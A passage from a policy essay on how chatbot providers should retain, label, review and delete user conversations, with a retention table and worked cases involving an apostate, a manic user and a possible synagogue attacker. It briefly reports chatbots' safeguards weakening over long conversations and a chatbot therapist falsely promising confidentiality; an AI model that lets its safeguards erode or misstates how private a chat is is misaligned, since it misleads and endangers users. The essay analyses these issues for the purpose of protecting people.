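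Xu and colleagues then built Fence, a prototype that applies rules users set in advance. If it detects a category the user has chosen to protect, it keeps the conversation out of memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours. Of the fifteen people who tried both Fence and ordinary memory controls, twelve found Fence's handling of memory easier to understand. With the ordinary controls, three found the memory settings unaided, and seven asked the chatbot to forget.

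The researchers also tested how well language models recognise the categories, using 1,300 messages that three people had labelled. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94.4% of the labels that applied, the best result of the four models, but about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong.

In ordinary use, a larger share of marked messages would probably be errors, because most messages have nothing to do with belief. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages concern belief, and Gemini makes mistakes at its average rate for the 15 categories. It would find 94 of the 100 but also mark about 550 of the other 9,900, so roughly six out of seven marked messages would have nothing to do with belief.

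A wrong label is tolerable in memory because the user loses some personalisation and can add the information back. In a provider's conversation logs, a wrong label could lead to the deletion of a chat that someone later needs as evidence, while a confession that the labelling missed would stay in the category with weaker protection.

If only chats about sensitive subjects are deleted after a day, an investigator can draw conclusions from the gaps, much as an official could from a blank religion box on a Turkish identity card. Fence also shows the detected categories in a banner above the message box, so a relative who picked up the phone before the chat was deleted could see "Ideological beliefs".

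### A private mode

A private mode lets users decide which conversations need protection and lets the provider keep ordinary chats for longer. But users have to know about the mode and turn it on before they write anything sensitive. About half of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed had not changed basic privacy settings, including some they said would make them more comfortable. The researchers therefore recommend storing chats only briefly by default and letting users opt in to longer storage.

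A private mode can also be less private than its name suggests. On Team and Enterprise accounts, Anthropic keeps incognito chats for at least 30 days, and the account's owner can export them. If the Sunday school teacher used the church's Team account, the church could read an incognito chat about losing faith.

### Equal protection for every chat

Under equal protection, staff need a specific reason to open any conversation, and the provider soon deletes each one unless the user chooses to keep it. A recipe gets the same protection as a confession, so the provider never has to tell them apart. However, companies lose material for improving their models, and users lose any chat they forget to save.

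Christakis would limit his proposed Sealed Mode to topics such as health, because people could use it to hide abuse if it accepted every subject. Equal protection deals with this risk by running automated danger checks on every chat. These checks would not need to detect anyone's religion, but they would still process health data, so providers in the EU would need a clearer legal basis for them.

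### How long to keep each record

The proposed periods apply to every user, whatever they talk about.

| Record | Purpose | Retention period | Who may open it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged chat | Continuing the conversation; live safety checks | 30 days after the last message, or longer if the user chooses | The user; reviewers only at the user's request or for a small random sample | Deletion by the user, or expiry |
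| Flagged excerpt | Responding to a possible danger | 7 days if a reviewer dismisses the alert; otherwise 6 months | An assigned reviewer, with a second person's approval | Dismissal, expiry or transfer to an incident file |
| Incident file | Investigating serious harm, a ban for violence or a police referral | 2 years, or until a related case ends | Named investigators; courts and regulators with legal authority; the user, who can request a copy | Expiry or the end of the case |
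| Safety label | Connecting warning signs across chats; finding errors | 90 days, then only totals without account details | Automated checks and assigned reviewers | Expiry, or a finding that the label was wrong |
| Access log | Detecting and proving misuse by staff | 6 years | Auditors and regulators; users, for entries about their own chats | Expiry only |

Three of these periods come from existing rules, but each is used slightly differently here. OpenAI and Anthropic set a 30-day limit for erasing a deleted chat. Here the 30 days start with the last message, even if the user doesn't delete the chat. The EU's AI Act requires providers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Here six months is the maximum for keeping flagged excerpts. The six-year period comes from HIPAA's rule on documentation, which may or may not cover access logs.

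The other periods are matters of judgement. Seven days gives a supervisor time to check a dismissed alert. Ninety days is long enough to connect the signs of many episodes of illness as they develop. Two years matches both California's general deadline for suing over an injury and Anthropic's limit for keeping flagged chats.

Deletion has to cover more than the visible text. When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, the memories Claude saved from it remain until the user deletes them separately. Under the proposed rules, these memories, the model's hidden reasoning and any copies in technical logs would expire with the chat. A written safety summary would count as a flagged excerpt.

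These limits will sometimes destroy evidence. Keeping everyone's chats for the 15 months that Michael Lines took to sue would preserve evidence in cases like his, but expose the chats of hundreds of millions of other people to theft and legal demands. A narrower remedy is for the provider to attach the account's chats from the previous 30 days to the excerpt whenever a serious alert occurs, encrypt them, and leave them unread unless the user or an investigator needs them.

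### Who may read a conversation, and who finds out

A reviewer should record a reason before opening a chat, and a second person should approve it. A snooping employee can invent a reason, but would find it harder to get a colleague to accept it. The approver should see only the alert, so that no extra person reads the chat. If each approval took one minute, 100,000 alerts would add about 1,700 hours of work, roughly one more full-time employee.

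If someone is in immediate danger, a reviewer should be able to open the chat first and get approval within 24 hours, because the person could die while the reviewer waits. Auditors would need to watch how often staff used this exception, because hospital staff have overused similar ones.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, a bill under consideration would require a companion chatbot to stop responding if it detected a second credible sign of intended self-harm or violence within 72 hours. A human moderator would then review the message in context and document a decision. That record would help auditors, but a suicidal user could lose the conversation during a crisis if no moderator were available.

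Users should also learn afterwards that someone opened their conversation. Christakis recommends notifying them where feasible when a provider escalates a chat for review, or at least giving them a log of the kinds of access. The notice should appear inside the account, in neutral words, within 30 days after the review ends. A provider could delay the notice if it would endanger someone, obstruct a police investigation, break a court's secrecy order or probably worsen an acute mental illness. Someone other than the reviewer should reconsider the delay every 90 days.

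Even a careful notice may stop a suicidal person from confiding in the chatbot again, and none of these exceptions solves this problem. Keeping all reviews secret might preserve their trust for a while, but only because they would not know how the company handled what they said.

### Advertising and training

A provider should not label users by religion, and it should not use labels that record a diagnosis or a safety risk for advertising or training. People who disclose an illness to get help have not agreed to let an advertiser benefit from it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to Christakis, personalisation was on by default and could draw on past chats and stored memories.

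A ban only on labelling people by belief would be easy to evade. An advertising system could link questions about Ramadan to purchases of certain products without recording that anyone is Muslim. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from the Consumer Federation of America and two other groups, would go further and ban the use of chat logs to choose or customise advertisements. Some state bills would do the same, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). The broader ban protects belief better because nobody has to decide which chats are religious.

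However, advertising helps pay for free access. Christakis reports that only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for a subscription, so a ban could leave poorer users with a worse service. Providers could still sell advertisements that do not depend on what users write, though these would probably earn less.

Winters and colleagues would require companies to get adults' consent before training on their chats, and would ban training on minors' chats. Their definition of training leaves out tests and changes that address risks of harm to users. Safety teams need an exception like this, but a company could describe many ordinary improvements as safety work. Limiting the exception to incident files from which staff have removed identifying details would be safer.

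### Police referrals

Providers should publish the threshold at which they call the police. A reasonable threshold is credible evidence that a user intends to kill or seriously injure someone else. A plan or a named target would strengthen the evidence, but a provider should not require either. Prayer, anger at a religion and violent fiction should never be enough on their own.

The provider should also publish, twice a year, how many alerts it received, how many chats staff read and how many cases they referred. If the police share the outcome, it should report how many referrals concerned a real danger. California will require yearly counts of crisis referrals, which is a limited precedent.

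An attacker could study the threshold and choose words that stay below it. Publishing the criteria in general terms, without the details of the automated check, would reduce this risk. Companies might also refer too many people to protect their reputations, but this would show in figures on the outcomes.

### Lawsuits and insolvency

When a lawsuit begins, a provider should ask the court to limit any legal hold to the accounts involved. If the case concerns users in general, as the New York Times's copyright suit does, the provider should propose a random sample. If one chat in 10,000 reproduces a newspaper article, a sample of one million chats would contain about 100 such chats, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth.

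The publishers could fairly object that a sample might miss the most damaging examples, and the judge might order more than a sample. The provider should then ask for the order to have an end date and tell users about it within a week. OpenAI took more than three weeks to tell its users about the order of May 2025.

If a provider becomes insolvent, it should delete each user's conversations unless that user agrees to transfer them to the named buyer, who may have different plans for them. Creditors would recover less money under this rule, and users who missed the message could lose chats they valued. Fewer users would lose chats if the provider gave 60 days' warning and an easy way to download them. The rule would mainly affect people who had chosen to save their chats, because unsaved ones would already have expired after 30 days.

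Winters and colleagues would ban the sale of chat logs, with no stated exception for bankruptcy. Opponents of a sale like Character.AI's could use such a law to argue that the company needs each user's consent.

### How the published proposals differ

Christakis and Winters et al. support many of the same protections but give less help with retention periods. Christakis wants strict limits in Sealed Mode but doesn't specify a number of days. He also recommends that a user's choice about training not affect how long the provider keeps a chat. The model bill by Winters et al. limits retention of chat logs to five years, with exceptions for legal duties. That would stop companies from keeping chats indefinitely, but five years is about 60 times as long as 30 days.

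The five-year limit may not cover some important data, such as safety scores. The bill defines a chat log as what the user enters, what the chatbot produces, and records of either. A company could argue that a safety score falls outside this definition and keep it for longer. When the first version of the bill appeared, Zweifel-Keegan warned that rules about inputs and outputs might miss some of the risks in a chatbot's hidden layers.

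The bill is stronger on enforcement. Users could sue for at least $5,000 per violation of its privacy rules, while Christakis leaves open whether companies, standards bodies or regulators should oversee Sealed Mode. But deleting records early does not violate a maximum retention period, so large penalties could encourage a company to erase evidence that a victim needs. A law should therefore also penalise the early deletion of incident files.

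The model bill would also require government bodies to get a wiretap warrant to obtain chats, which is generally harder to get than an ordinary search warrant. A federal bill based on it, introduced in July 2026, would require a warrant and add a right to delete chat logs, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the model bill.

One provision of the model bill conflicts with Christakis's proposal because it forbids a provider from describing a user's chat log as confidential. This would stop a chatbot from making the false promise that Character.AI's fictional therapist made. It could also stop a company from accurately describing a sealed chat, for which Christakis suggests names such as "Health Confidential". The ban should cover only false or misleading claims.

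Xu and colleagues' design does not cover the provider's own logs or staff access, but one of their findings applies to both. Participants did not simply trust a chatbot that said it had forgotten something. One asked the chatbot to recall a phone number and still did not believe it when it said it could not. The researchers recommend a record that comes from the system itself rather than from the model's answers. A provider could similarly show users the date it erased each chat, without recording the chat's subject.

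### A user leaving a religion where that is a crime

Suppose a user in a country that punishes apostasy writes, "I no longer believe in Islam. How do I get through Ramadan without my brothers noticing?" The message shows no intention to hurt anyone, so no staff member should read it. The provider creates no religion label and deletes the chat after 30 days, or sooner if the user asks.

Thirty days is still a long time for someone the police might arrest tomorrow. Google's 72 hours for temporary chats would be safer, and a sealed chat that leaves no stored copy would be safer still. But a 72-hour default for everyone would erase the earlier messages that might explain another user's developing illness. A provider could offer sealed chats for any subject alongside the 30-day default, though the people who need them most may not know they exist.

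Now suppose the user adds, "If they find out, I'd rather be dead." A self-harm check should flag this, and the provider would normally keep the excerpt for six months. A reviewer could not remove the religious part, because it explains the danger. The provider would then keep this user's data longer than an ordinary user's, even though this user urgently needs it deleted early.

Reviewers should therefore be able to delete an excerpt as soon as they have responded if the record itself puts the user at risk. The access log would list the reason for deletion as "risk from record", without mentioning religion. The provider should not alert relatives or the local police, since either might be the threat. The only help left would be the chatbot's reply and perhaps a crisis service abroad, and these may do little for someone in immediate danger.

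### A user who believes he is a prophet

On 1 May, a man asks a chatbot whether God ever called prophets late in life. On 15 May he writes that he is a prophet, has not slept for four nights and has stopped taking his lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. The safety check should flag the sleeplessness and the stopped medication, but a claim to be a prophet should not trigger a flag on its own.

The rules work fairly well if the check flags him. The chatbot can stop encouraging the belief and suggest that he contact his doctor. The label lasts 90 days, so later checks can link new warning signs to this one. The provider also attaches the previous 30 days of chats to the excerpt, which keeps the 1 May question.

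Notifying him is more difficult, because a message that staff have read his conversation could strengthen his belief that powerful people are watching him. The provider could delay the notice until he recovers, but it may not know when he has. If the delay lasted longer than six months, the excerpt could be deleted before he learned that it existed, so the provider should keep it for at least 90 days after notifying him, even if this exceeds the usual limit.

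The rules fail more seriously if the check misses him. His unsaved chats would disappear after 30 days, and he might recover months later with no evidence of what the chatbot told him. The provider could benefit from a poor safety check because it would have fewer records of its own failures. Reading a random sample of unflagged chats would help measure how often this happens, but it would not recover his conversation. The provider should also keep each model version and its test results for several years, which would give him some evidence without exposing other users.

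A 30-day default would also leave fewer chats for users to donate to researchers. Researchers at Stanford (2026) told a Canadian Senate study that AI companies had rarely made data available, so the researchers had asked users to contribute their own conversations. Only a few dozen people had come forward, though the researchers thought that probably hundreds or thousands had similar delusions. Providers could offer users a simple way to save a conversation for research, although someone in a manic episode may not be able to make that decision.

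### A user planning to attack a place of worship

Suppose a user asks when a synagogue is busiest, then which doors stay locked during services, and later which rifle is easiest to hide. A visitor might ask the first question and a volunteer guard the second. But the sequence should cause alarm, so the safety check needs to cover the whole conversation.

Long conversations can also weaken a chatbot's own safeguards. In *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested how chatbots respond to people at risk of radicalisation. The average risk score for mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations progressed.

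In this case the chatbot should refuse to help, and a reviewer should open the conversation immediately under the emergency exception. If the evidence meets the published threshold, the provider calls the police, gives them the relevant messages and opens an incident file. It does not notify the user while doing so could endanger the congregation or the investigation. The file should include enough account information to recognise the user if they return after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

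The file also has to mention the synagogue, because the police need to know whom to protect. This does not break the rule against religion labels, which covers only the user's own beliefs. But the provider should leave the detail in the text and not create a searchable category for hostility to a religion. Such a category could include people who criticise a faith after suffering abuse in it.

The case is hardest when the user says the questions are for a novel and the reviewer believes it. The provider deletes the excerpt after seven days. If the user attacks the synagogue a year later, the access log will record that someone opened the chat because of a possible threat, but nobody will be able to check whether the reviewer's decision was reasonable. Keeping dismissed alerts for two years would preserve the evidence needed to check it, but would also preserve the private conversations of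 many novelists, worshippers and angry former believers who never planned to hurt anyone.
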